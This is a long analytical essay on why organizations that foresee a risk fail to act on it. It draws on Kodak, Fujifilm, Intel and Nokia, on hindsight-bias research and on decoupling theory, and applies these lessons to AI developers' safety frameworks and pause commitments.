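# Why organizations that foresee a risk still fail to act, and what that implies for AI labs

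## What it means to foresee a risk and not act on it

Organizations often learn of a danger years before it does any damage, and some do little about it. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins named this pattern in *Predictable Surprises* (2008, first published in 2004). *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (Bazerman, 2006) defines a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organization off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to expect it. That definition is narrow, because an engineer or a middle manager may know of the danger while the board has only part of the information or a softened version. A looser definition that covers such cases is a harm that some people in an organization saw coming but that the organization did not act on in time.

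Researchers cite Kodak, Nokia, BP, NASA and the banks of 2008 as examples of organizations that foresaw a risk and failed to act on it. The subject now also matters for companies that build advanced AI models, because several have published lists of the dangers they expect from their own products.

### Recognition, priority, mobilization

Bazerman and Watkins divide prevention into three tasks. Leaders have to recognize the threat, prioritize it over other concerns, and mobilize the money, people and authority needed to respond. Failing at any one of these tasks is enough to allow the harm to happen.

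A hypothetical dairy cools its milk with ammonia, a poisonous gas. The maintenance chief finds corrosion in a pressure vessel and writes to the directors that it has about a one in fifty chance of bursting each year. A new vessel would cost $3 million and close the plant for two weeks. The directors accept the warning and record it in the minutes, so the dairy has passed the first step. It fails the second if they rank the vessel below a new bottling line that year and again the following year. The directors might instead rank the vessel first. The dairy would still fail the third step if nobody received the $3 million or the power to stop production, and the plant manager, whose bonus depends on litres shipped, kept postponing the replacement.

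The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A better inspection team would not help this dairy, which already knows about the vessel. Bazerman also uses the steps to diagnose failures. He argues that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Clinton administration failed mainly to prioritize the threat, since a commission under Vice President Al Gore had already described the weakness of airport security, while the Bush administration later failed to recognize it. He adds that the parties involved seldom agree. Clinton and Gore may well have recognized climate change and made it a high priority, but they could not mobilize a response without Congress.

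### Why knowledge stalls

Five mechanisms recur in the best-known cases of leaders failing to act on a risk they foresaw, often two or three at once. Most people give only one reason when asked why leaders don't act, which Bazerman considers a mistake because a remedy for one cause leaves the others in place.

Incentives are the most familiar reason organizations fail to act on a risk they foresee. People focus on what the organization pays and promotes them for, and leaders rarely earn rewards for preventing a disaster the public never knew was possible.

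A proxy metric is a quantity people measure in place of the thing that matters. Injury rates, for instance, are easy to calculate but are a poor guide to the chance that a refinery will explode, so managers can see the rates improve while that chance grows.

Career risk is the personal harm an employee or manager expects from reporting bad news or arguing for delay. When that risk is high, people warn their superiors late and in milder words, or not at all. Senior people may then sincerely believe that things are going well.

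Sunk capability means the skills, equipment, revenue and habits a company has built for its current business, which lose value if the company changes course. A company can foresee a new technology, or even invent it, and still have good reason to want it to arrive slowly.

The last mechanism is the repeated waiver. A waiver is a decision to proceed when a safety rule requires a stop. Each waiver that ends without an accident makes the next easier to grant, until departing from the rule becomes standard practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

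Practitioners describe much the same list. Kleffner and Campbell (2012), in *The Organizational Barriers to Preventing Catastrophes*, asked 22 experts on business and risk why prevention fails. About a quarter of the answers cited pressure to produce, and some described cultures where bad news is unwelcome. Almost half cited a failure to perceive the risk, but the experts included in this category short-term focus and long familiarity with a fault, where people have the information and have stopped noticing it. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that most disasters are never foreseen. The percentages are also rough, since there were only 22 respondents.

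### Rules on paper

Organizations that ignore a danger often have a rule against it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed an explanation for how the rule and the contrary practice can coexist for years. They argued that organizations adopt formal structures (departments, policies, written procedures) partly to coordinate work, as the standard account held, but also because courts, professions and the public regard these structures as proper, and that an organization without them loses legitimacy, and with it resources.

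Rules that arrive this way often obstruct the daily work. Enforcing them strictly would make the organization less efficient, but scrapping them would cause it to lose its standing, so it keeps the rules and lets daily practice differ from them. This is called decoupling. The organization inspects lightly or only for show, sets vague goals, and keeps awkward data out of view. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

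Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that holds such an organization together "in no way fraudulent", since staff assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Trustees, accrediting agencies and government bodies make the same assumption and tend to accept credentials and stated goals at face value, which spares them from having to inspect. A safety policy decoupled from actual practice can therefore look sound to the people who wrote it.

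Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the gap between policy and practice has become less common than a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow a procedure faithfully but it does little for its purpose. An outside compliance check would find nothing wrong in such a case. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, found evidence of a reverse pattern, practice without a formal policy, in a national panel of police agencies. Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where competing pressures made flexibility valuable. Some organizations avoid committing to things they already do so that they can stop later, so the lack of a commitment is weak evidence that nobody is doing the work.

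Decoupling has also occurred at technology companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who had worked on responsible AI at such companies. Colleagues generally welcomed the aims of responsible AI workers, but the workers' recommendations stalled when they threatened to delay a product launch. Their results were hard to express in the metrics that governed rewards, frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and those who pressed a point took a personal risk. The study predates the safety frameworks that AI developers use now. Its sample is also small, and many people declined to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so it shows that decoupling happened in this industry but not how common it was.

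### Who bears the harm

Kodak and Nokia stood to lose their own markets, but an explosion, a failed bank or a dangerous AI model mostly harms people outside the organization responsible. That organization therefore has a weaker reason to act, even when it fully believes the warning.

Suppose a burst vessel at the dairy would do $100 million of damage, nearly all of it to people who live nearby, and the dairy itself is worth $10 million. If the chance of a burst is one in fifty each year, the expected damage is $2 million a year. The owners' share cannot exceed $200,000 a year, because the owners of a limited company can lose no more than the company itself. A new vessel, spread over ten years, costs $300,000 a year, which is far less than the town's expected loss but more than the owners'. Better information about the corrosion would not make the vessel a good investment for the owners unless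 it raised the estimated odds of a burst considerably.

Psychological biases have the same effect. Bazerman cites research that people find events more vivid when they affect themselves or those close to them, and that they discount the future most heavily when it is distant, uncertain and somebody else's. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers do return some of the cost to the organization, a bank can fail because of its own mistake, and most managers do not want to harm their neighbours. But the organization still bears only part of the harm, and competition can cancel these pressures if a firm that holds back alone loses business to a rival that runs the same risk.

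The two kinds of case therefore need different explanations. A company that fails to save itself had a motive to act, so one should look for something inside it that kept it from seeing the risk or acting on it. When the harm falls on others, the company's motive may have been too weak from the start, and outside pressure can help more.

### The trouble with hindsight

Researchers pick cases of ignored warnings because disaster followed, so the cases are a biased sample. A pressure vessel with a one in fifty chance of bursting each year has about an 18 percent chance of bursting within ten years. If a hundred dairies each had such a vessel and ignored a memo warning about it, about 18 would have an accident in that time, and investigators would find the memo in the files each time. No one would study the other 82, or the many memos at other plants that were wrong. We can learn rather little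 from an ignored warning in a failed company's records until we know how many similar warnings are in the records of companies that came to no harm.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a warning. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports three experiments on this. In the first, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some read an account with no ending. Others read one whose last sentence presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened (three of the four endings were false). In all 24 comparisons, readers told that an outcome had occurred rated it likelier than readers given no ending did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also weighed the evidence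 differently. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats scored 5.8 among readers told of a British victory, 4.3 among those given no ending, and 4.1 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

Fischhoff then asked new readers to answer as if they did not know the ending. In the third experiment, he asked readers to guess the answers of other students who had not known it. The effect barely shrank, to 9.2 and 8.7 points. People who know how a story ended tend to credit its characters with foresight they may never have had.

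The evidence since then is extensive but mixed. Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 scholarly papers feature the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful direct replication of the 1975 design, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The size of the bias in short written vignettes is therefore unsettled, although *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, says that the bias has turned up in many kinds of laboratory experiment and in everyday life as well. The same review concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct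 how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

The idea of a predictable surprise is itself open to hindsight bias. Bazerman wrote after September 11 that the US government had all the data it needed to see dangerous gaps in airline security. He concedes that nobody could have been expected to predict the actual plot, but a general weakness also tends to seem obvious once somebody has exploited it. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

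Three questions help establish how a risk looked before the harm occurred. The first is who knew about it. Answering this requires names, ranks and documents that predate the harm, because staff may know about a risk that the board does not. The second is how confident they were. A stated probability is the best evidence. Without one, it helps to know whether the people who gave the warning asked for money or delay because of it, and how often they had raised false alarms. The third is whether comparable organizations with the same information acted. If some did, action was possible, and the explanation should lie in something particular to the organization that failed. If none did, either the evidence was weaker than it now appears or they all faced the same pressure.

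### Promises made in advance

AI developers are unusually good subjects for these tests, because many of them have written down in advance which severe risks they fear from their models, how they will assess those risks and how they will respond. These documents, called safety frameworks, consist largely of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the developer will have stated safeguards in place or delay work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that could meaningfully help novices to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at which point the developer would tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, goes further and says it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required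 level of security, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the researcher Holden Karnofsky argued that such commitments let people prepare without first agreeing on whether catastrophe is imminent. They also record, before any harm, what the developer knew and which response it thought adequate, so anyone can later check whether it did what it promised. However, developers revise their commitments unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February 2026. Developers may also fail to fully keep the promises they leave unchanged. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett, also cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, has argued that the high cost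 of a pause gives them a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

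## Kodak and digital photography: when existing strengths stand in the way

Eastman Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, more than 36 years after one of its engineers built the first portable digital camera. The company had spent billions of dollars preparing for digital photography, contrary to the popular story that it buried the invention to protect its film sales. Scholars disagree about how much its attachment to film explains the failure.

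### What Kodak knew

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer in Kodak's camera division, finished his prototype digital camera in 1975. It took 10,000-pixel pictures and needed a television to display them. Sasson and his manager showed it to senior managers several times and obtained a patent in 1978, but Kodak did not put it on sale. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that managers doubted customers wanted to view photographs on a television, and thought the images too coarse and the camera too expensive. These objections were sensible, since a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about 10 million pixels, a thousand times as many as the prototype's pictures.

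Some managers also worried about the film business. When Sasson's supervisor asked the head of the division, Douglass Harvey, whether the work should go on, Harvey replied, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." The exchange appears in Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, a working paper that preceded the article. The paper also reports that Kodak made its first forecasts of the change in 1978 and expected digital technology to replace film in the 2000s. In an interview with *The Economist*, reproduced in *Dead Media Beat* (2012), former Kodak executive Larry Matteson recalled writing a report in 1979 that predicted the switch would begin with government reconnaissance, move on to professional photographers and reach the mass market by 2010. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002.

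So people inside Kodak knew early about the threat from digital photography, but it is harder to establish how confident they were. Matteson was describing his report some 30 years after he wrote it, and a manager in 1985 could not have worked out how much to spend that year from a forecast that digital would replace film at some point in the 2000s.

Kodak's leaders began to take the prospect of digital photography seriously in August 1981, when Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera in Tokyo. From the early 1980s Kodak put a third of its research budget into digital technology, according to the January 2022 draft of *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*. It built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986. In 1991 it launched the first commercial digital single-lens reflex camera, which cost at least $20,000 and sold 974 units in three years. It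 designed and manufactured the QuickTake 100, a consumer camera that Apple sold from 1994. In 2004 and 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company.

### Film profits and digital losses

Kodak's founder, George Eastman, realized in the 1890s that the profit was in film. He sold cameras cheaply because he expected each one to lead to sales of at least twenty rolls. This was still profitable a century later. Kodak's revenue peaked at nearly $16 billion in 1996 and its profit at $2.5 billion in 1999, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted in *Kodak on its deathbed* (Braverman, 2012). In 2000 the photography business, which was still mostly film, earned $1.4 billion on sales of $10.2 billion, a margin of about 14%, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018).

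Digital photography lost money for most of the same period. In 1992 a securities analyst, Ty Govatos, put the cost of what he called Kodak's "10-year panic in electronic photography" at $200 million to $400 million a year. The chief executive, George Fisher, had expected digital products to break even in 1997, but they lost $440 million that year and did not break even until 2003. By 2011 film profits had fallen to $34 million, and the consumer digital business lost $349 million.

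Kodak's management had little to do with the thin margins on digital cameras. Willy Shih, who ran the company's consumer digital division from 1997 to 2003, explains why in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline*. To make color film, a factory had to coat a moving sheet of plastic with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each to a precise thickness, at 300 feet per minute and in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. Digital cameras were assembled from standard parts that any good engineer could buy, so Kodak's century of experience with coatings gave it no advantage, and dozens of companies entered the market. Kodak's sunk capability was its coating lines, its chemists and its arrangements with shops that developed film.

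### The case for inertia

Most academic accounts attribute Kodak's failure to inertia, meaning the habits, beliefs and commitments that keep a successful company on its old course after conditions change. The best-known study of inertia in photography is about Polaroid, which made instant cameras. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines how managers' beliefs affected Polaroid's ability to adapt as it moved into digital imaging.

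Polaroid had the technology. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital imaging made up more than 40 percent of its research spending, according to Davies in *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides based on the study. Gavetti describes what happened next in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. By 1993 the group had a working prototype of a consumer camera with a million pixels, perhaps the first anywhere. Senior managers believed, as Eastman had, that a photography company sells cameras at or below cost and makes its money on film. A digital camera used no film, so they did not see it as a business. The group had to turn to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped, and Polaroid did not launch a digital camera until 1996. Established products still brought in more than 90 percent of its revenue in 1997, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

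The researchers argue that a company can overcome inertia in its capabilities while inertia in its leaders' thinking remains. Polaroid developed new capabilities, but its leaders kept judging the results by a model of the business that no longer applied. More research spending would not have helped, because the obstacle was how the leaders chose among the technologies Polaroid's own staff built.

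Customers can have a similar effect. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower studied makers of computer disk drives in *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (1996). The leading firms mastered difficult new technologies when their existing customers asked for them, but repeatedly fell behind on smaller drives that were technically simpler. Seagate had working 3.5-inch drives in the mid-1980s. Its marketing staff showed them to its main customers, desktop computer makers, who wanted more storage than the small drives offered. Sales forecasts were low, so managers shelved the project. A new firm, Conner Peripherals, then sold 3.5-inch drives to portable computer makers.

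The small drive could be passed over without any senior executive opposing it. Middle managers decide which proposals to put forward and which projects get the best engineers. They favor projects with an identifiable buyer because one that finds no market can damage their careers. Customers therefore influence what a company invests in.

*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert's study of US newspapers facing the internet, suggests that making managers more afraid of a new technology overcomes only one of two kinds of inertia. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where the money goes, and routine rigidity is a failure to change how people work once they have the money. When newspaper managers came to see the internet as a threat to their survival, resource rigidity eased and they invested heavily in websites. But routine rigidity got worse. Managers centralized decisions,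 cut back on experiments and fell back on what they knew, and many of the expensive new sites largely reproduced the printed paper. Papers did better when they brought in outsiders and separated the online business from the newsroom, so that its staff could treat the internet as an opportunity.

### The case against

Natalya Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor, who did the most detailed work on Kodak, think inertia explains little of its decline. They read its annual reports, regulatory filings, executives' speeches and internal technical reports, and interviewed 27 people who had made or influenced its decisions. They found that over several decades and under different leaders, Kodak tried nearly everything that management scholars recommend. It invested early, set up separate units, funded employees' start-ups, bought companies in other fields and hired two chief executives from outside.

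In one attempt, Kodak introduced its own photocopier in 1975, and by 1978 it had more than half of the market for high-volume machines. Xerox responded by overhauling its factories and product development, and IBM entered the same segment. By 1984, Kodak's share had fallen below 20 percent. Its copier division lost $360 million in 1989, and Kodak sold the sales and service business in 1996.

Kodak also tried drugs. It had a library of 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research, and in 1988 it bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, hoping to turn some of them into medicines. Credit rating agencies downgraded Kodak because of the debt. Several promising drugs failed in trials, and mergers between other drug companies soon left Sterling small by comparison. The health division still supplied about a quarter of Kodak's earnings in 1991. Fisher, who arrived two years later,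 said that film was the only one of Kodak's three main businesses generating significant cash and could not fund the other two. In 1994 Kodak sold the Sterling businesses for a total of about $6.2 billion, more than it had paid, not counting interest and the money it had since invested.

Timing made digital photography difficult for Kodak. Film sales kept growing through most of the 1990s, while digital cameras remained expensive, drained their batteries and produced files that home computers could barely handle. One inkjet printer on sale in 1996 took ten minutes to print a large color photograph. In each year's results, the old business looked healthy and the new one looked like a waste of money, and analysts told Kodak's managers the same. When demand arrived, prices fell fast. Then phones with good cameras made most separate digital cameras unnecessary and undercut the home printer business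 on which Kodak had based its last attempt at recovery.

Sony's experience is strong evidence for this view. Sony had no film business to protect and wanted to sell electronic cameras to everyone. Yet its 1981 prototype took six years to reach American shops, where it cost $4,000 instead of the $660 Sony had first suggested, and by then Sony was aiming it at newspapers. Since even Sony could not create a consumer market in the 1980s, Kodak probably did not miss one by being reluctant.

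Polaroid's chief executive, Gary DiCamillo, said in 1997 that he expected revenue from digital photography but was "not sure about profit", and that the business model did not work without something like film to sell. Tripsas and Gavetti treat this belief as what held the company back, but it was a fairly good forecast of what camera makers would earn. Polaroid's managers may have been rigid and also right that the digital camera would not save the company, in which case launching it in 1993 would have changed less than the study implies.

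The rival account also calls for caution. Former Kodak managers have an interest in remembering themselves as far-sighted, and executives write letters to shareholders partly to reassure them. Vinokurova and Kapoor reduced this problem by checking the interviews against documents from the time, and they grant that there was probably some inertia. A larger problem is that much of their evidence concerns money spent and products launched. In Gilbert's terms, that evidence rules out resource rigidity but not routine rigidity.

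Some of what Kodak did with the money resembles what Gilbert's newspapers did. It worked hard on hybrid products that kept customers buying film. The Photo CD, introduced in 1992, let people who had their film developed also get the pictures on a disc. It suited businesses that handled many images, such as estate agencies, but Kodak marketed it to families, who did not want it, because the consumer division was the company's largest and had the most to spend on a launch. In 1996 Kodak and four Japanese companies brought out a new film format with some digital features and sold fewer than half the cameras they had expected. As late as 2001, Kodak was using its annual report to celebrate a chemical advance that doubled film's ability to amplify an image, alongside a new line of digital cameras. This suggests that Kodak's habits shaped its response even when they did not limit its budget, though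 it does not show that a less film-minded company would have survived.

Kodak believed the warning about digital photography and invested early in the technology, although its story is usually used to teach companies to do those two things. By Bazerman and Watkins's three steps, it recognized the threat, gave it a fairly high priority and mobilized a great deal of money. Kodak is therefore a poor example of a predictable surprise in the strict sense, and a better example of a harm that early action may not have been enough to prevent. Its shareholders might not have done better if managers had abandoned film sooner, since Shih estimates that this would have meant giving up billions of dollars in profit with nothing ready to replace it.

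### Fujifilm

Fujifilm is a useful comparison because it faced the same threat with similar information. It dominated film sales in Japan as Kodak did in America, its managers also saw the change coming, and it spent a similar share of its sales on research. In January 2012, Fujifilm's market value was about $12.6 billion and Kodak's was $220 million, according to PetaPixel's *Kodak vs. Fujifilm* (2012).

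Fujifilm's recovery suggests that film companies were not bound to fail. It also suggests that they didn't have to win in digital cameras to survive, because Fujifilm recovered largely by applying its knowledge of fine chemicals and thin coatings to materials for flat-panel screens, cosmetics and medicine. Part of what Kodak treated as its ability to make film was a broader ability to make complicated chemical products, which was still valuable.

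Kodak had seen this too, which is why it bought Sterling. The two companies' strategies diverged in the mid-1990s, when Kodak sold its drug businesses and spun off its chemicals subsidiary, Eastman Chemical, to pay down debt and concentrate on pictures. Someone who favors the inertia explanation can point out that Kodak, when forced to choose, chose the business it had always been in. Vinokurova and Kapoor can reply that the debt forced the choice, and that few people in 1994 would have advised abandoning the most profitable consumer franchise in photography. Both explanations are plausible, and one surviving company is not enough evidence to decide between them. Fujifilm was also smaller, with at most 81,000 employees to Kodak's 145,000, so it had less to dismantle. Still, the comparison shows that it helps to ask, before debt narrows the options, which skills a threat would make worthless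 and which could be profitable in other businesses.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel, which began in 1968 as a maker of memory chips, did leave that business, but its leaders were among the last to accept the change. *Fading Memories* (1994), by the Stanford strategy scholar Robert Burgelman, reconstructs the exit. Intel's share of the market for dynamic random-access memory, the standard working memory of a computer, fell from over 80 percent in 1974 to little more than 1 percent in 1984 as Japanese manufacturers produced better and cheaper chips. Its executives still thought of Intel as a memory company and kept funding memory research, even though its factories had mostly stopped making memory.

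The cause was Intel's rule of giving factory capacity to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which chipmakers print many chips at once, and a factory can process only so many wafers a week.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Intel factory can start 1,000 wafers a week. A wafer of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, earns $1,000, and a wafer of memory earns $400. If customers order 300 wafers' worth of microprocessors, the planners fill those orders first and give the other 700 wafers to memory. A year later microprocessor orders have doubled to 600, so memory gets 400. Foreign competition then cuts earnings on memory to $100 a wafer. A manager who wants to keep 300 wafers for memory while microprocessor customers are waiting must now justify giving up $270,000 a week. Choices like this, repeated over several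 years and many factories, took Intel most of the way out of memory without anyone proposing that it leave.

The rule worked because of several features that seldom occur together. The two products competed for the same scarce resource, and the same factories could make either, so planners could compare them in a single unit. The comparison used current earnings, which the finance department already tracked, rather than a ten-year forecast of the industry. Production planners and middle managers applied the rule in their ordinary work. None of them had to tell the founders that their first product was finished, which removed most of the career risk of acting on the bad news. The executives could have overruled the planners to protect memory, but they let the rule stand.

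In mid-1985 Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said he would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove recounts this in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) and adds that only one of Intel's eight chip factories was still producing memory when they made the decision. The exit was painful, with layoffs and plant closures, but it was far smaller than it would have been ten years earlier.

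Intel's rule moved the company in the right direction because microprocessors happened to earn more per wafer than memory at the time. A rule at Kodak that gave resources to whatever earned most would have sent every dollar to film until it was too late, since digital photography did not break even until 2003. Kodak's coating machines could not have made image sensors in any case.

### Sunk capability at an AI developer

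A company that has grown by training ever larger AI models also has sunk capability. Its researchers have built their skills and reputations on making models more capable. It has signed contracts for computing power that it must pay for even if it stops training. Its revenue depends on customers who will move to a competitor if the next model is late or disappointing. Suppose such a company pays $12 billion a year for computing, half of it meant for training, and its safety framework requires a three-month halt to training. During the halt, the company would pay $1.5 billion for computing it had planned to use for training. It could use some of that computing to serve customers or run safety tests, but managers would know the figure when they decided whether the model had reached the capability threshold.

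Christensen and Bower's argument about other industries implies that AI safety work will attract money when paying customers want it, as they do when a model leaks confidential data or gives unreliable answers. Work to prevent harm to people who are not customers lacks that demand. Gilbert's findings suggest that a developer alarmed by the dangers of its models might spend much more on safety research without changing how it approves and releases them, or might even make that process more rigid. This is a conjecture from research on newspapers, but outsiders could check it by looking at who can stop a release as well as at the size of the safety budget.

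Intel's rule of allocating factory capacity by earnings would do harm if AI labs applied it to computing power. Testing a model for dangerous abilities earns nothing directly, so it would get only the computing power left over. An if-then commitment could still follow Intel's procedure, in which the company settled the rule before the hard case arose and ordinary staff applied it without having to win an argument with the founders. But following Intel's rule made the company money every week, whereas a commitment to delay costs money each time it applies, so executives have far more reason to overrule it.

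The Kodak analogy also fails at a more basic level, because the danger to Kodak lay in being late to a technology that would arrive whatever it did, while the danger to an AI developer comes partly from its own product. The developer can reduce that part by building the product later or not at all, although a competitor may still build something similar. Existing strengths gave Kodak a reason to slow down a new technology, but they give an AI developer a reason to speed one up. The standard advice to companies in Kodak's position is to invest sooner, free the new business from the caution of the old one and launch before a rival does. An AI developer that followed this advice would reach its capability thresholds earlier, with less time to prepare the safeguards it had promised.

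## Nokia and the smartphone: when bad news is dangerous to report

Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about a third in 2010, and in 2013 it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Like Kodak, Nokia saw the threat early and tried to respond. But many of its managers later said the effort had been in trouble for years and that they had been too frightened to tell the people in charge.

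These accounts come mainly from Vuori and Huy's *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), which draws on 76 interviews conducted between November 2012 and February 2014. Vuori and Huy chose people who knew the events of 2005 to 2010 well, rather than sampling at random. They personally contacted top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, and promised them anonymity. They interviewed several people more than once, including the former chief executive. "Middle manager" here includes vice presidents two levels below the chief executive.

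Nokia's leaders had plenty of warning. A senior strategy manager said the company had good specifications of the iPhone about a year before its launch. When a market review named the lack of touch screens as Nokia's biggest weakness, the chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, forwarded it with the words "Please take action on this." Internal documents from the time confirm that top managers gave touch screens a high priority. In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, they recognized the threat, prioritized it, and thought they had mobilized the company against it.

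### The loop

Nokia's top managers were afraid of Apple, Google and the stock market. One recalled his hair standing on end when he learned that the iPhone would run an extension of the Mac's operating system, which Apple had been developing for decades. Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was difficult to work with, and a replacement called MeeGo was years away. Saying so publicly would have hurt sales of the Symbian phones Nokia depended on each quarter, so executives praised Symbian and played down the iPhone. Their own staff heard the same message. Managers put pressure on the people below them without fully explaining why.

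Middle managers therefore heard constant demands for speed and little about how good the competition was. Many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because the first version lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the day. They were frightened by what happened inside the company. Interviewees described the chairman, Jorma Ollila, shouting at people in front of their colleagues, and another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganizations forced some staff to reapply for their jobs. One software manager lost part of the job after telling superiors that a schedule was impossible, because somebody else would always promise to meet it.

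So middle managers reported good news. One said a supervisor had told staff to shift the data points on a chart before executives saw it. Another described a unit that knew it would be late but waited for another to admit a delay first, so it could quietly take an extra six weeks. A third knew that hiding a problem would hurt him more later, and compared hiding it to putting off the dentist. Vuori and Huy take this as evidence that fear, rather than calculated self-interest, drove such behavior.

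Top managers then made plans based on these reports. One of them said that phones came out one or two years late, but that in every conversation the phone was one or two months from ready. Given what the executives had heard, it was sensible each time to skip a six-month repair on a phone due in two months, so Nokia patched Symbian for years without rebuilding it. The patches made the next phone slower to develop, which frightened top managers further, and they pressed harder. The N97, which Nokia had announced as its answer to the iPhone, came out in 2009 and worked badly. One top manager was surprised that something was so wrong.

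Vuori and Huy identify two conditions that made the loop stronger. First, few top managers knew enough about software to judge a prototype. Steve Jobs also frightened people at Apple, but he was close enough to the technology that they could hardly mislead him. Second, Finland had no other employer of Nokia's standing, so a manager who fell out of favor had few good places to go. A few managers who were rich or eminent enough not to worry spoke bluntly, but executives dismissed their views.

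### Bad software or bad news?

In *The curse of agility*, Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021) reject this explanation outright and attribute Nokia's decline to its choices about technology and organization. They interviewed 28 former Nokia executives and industry experts.

They argue that Symbian was technically weak because Nokia adapted it to each phone, which left dozens of versions that were not fully compatible. An application written for one model might not run on another, so developers moved to Apple's and Google's systems, where the work was easier. Around 2007 Kallasvuo and his circle also chose a processor design suited to cheap phones, and Nokia then tried to match its rivals' features with slower hardware. Between 2007 and 2013 Nokia worked on seven operating systems, some of which competed for staff and money.

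Nokia's leaders believed in "strategic agility", the ability to change direction quickly. Between 2000 and 2013 they carried out three large restructurings and made major adjustments in practically every other year. Some employees ended up with several bosses, and minor decisions took rounds of meetings and bargaining. The top team had no chief technology officer from around 2007 until 2010. INSEAD Knowledge's *Strategic Decisions Caused Nokia's Failure* also traces the trouble to reorganization, specifically to decisions made between 2001 and 2005, when results were still strong. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD presents a third view, closer to the usual story about Kodak, in which Nokia was a well-run company that kept to the choices that had made it successful.

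The two main accounts differ most on what top managers knew. Lamberg and colleagues think these managers understood Symbian's problems fairly clearly. Vuori and Huy's own evidence partly supports this, since one executive told them he had known that Symbian needed replacing as soon as possible. If so, the false information was mostly about how fast Nokia's engineers could fix or replace Symbian. Some bad news also reached the top intact, so silence cannot explain all of Nokia's inaction. Lamberg and colleagues quote a Symbian engineer who recalled telling Nokia's leaders directly what the system needed to attract outside developers, and getting no support.

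But Lamberg and colleagues also list as an unanswered question why executives believed in Symbian for so long. One answer could be that they heard for years that the next phone was almost ready. Reorganization fits both accounts, because it slowed decisions and made people afraid for their jobs. The explanations are more compatible than Lamberg and colleagues suggest. Still, if Symbian was as limited as they say, honest reports might have led Nokia to abandon it sooner but still not have saved its lead. Vuori and Huy note that Samsung seems to have been the only established phone maker to prosper, and it did so by adopting Google's Android instead of relying on its own software.

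### Memories of a failure

When Vuori and Huy began their interviews, everyone already knew that Nokia had lost. To limit the effects of hindsight, they asked about specific events instead of general impressions, separately asked people at different levels about the same events, and checked the answers against nearly 1,000 articles and books and some confidential documents. They showed their model to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings.

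The most useful evidence of fear at Nokia dates from before the collapse, so hindsight could not have shaped it. In 2007, a Finnish newspaper reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions, and a consultant's report named lack of courage as a problem. Two employees' private notes from 2005 to 2007 also mention colleagues' fear.

It is harder to show that their fear caused the bad plans. Because of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff described, a middle manager in 2013 could easily have remembered a vague worry as a firm judgment. The story also suits both groups, since middle managers can say they knew but did not dare speak, and executives can say nobody told them. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if one side's account embarrassed the other. And nearly nine in ten managers who received the summary did not reply.

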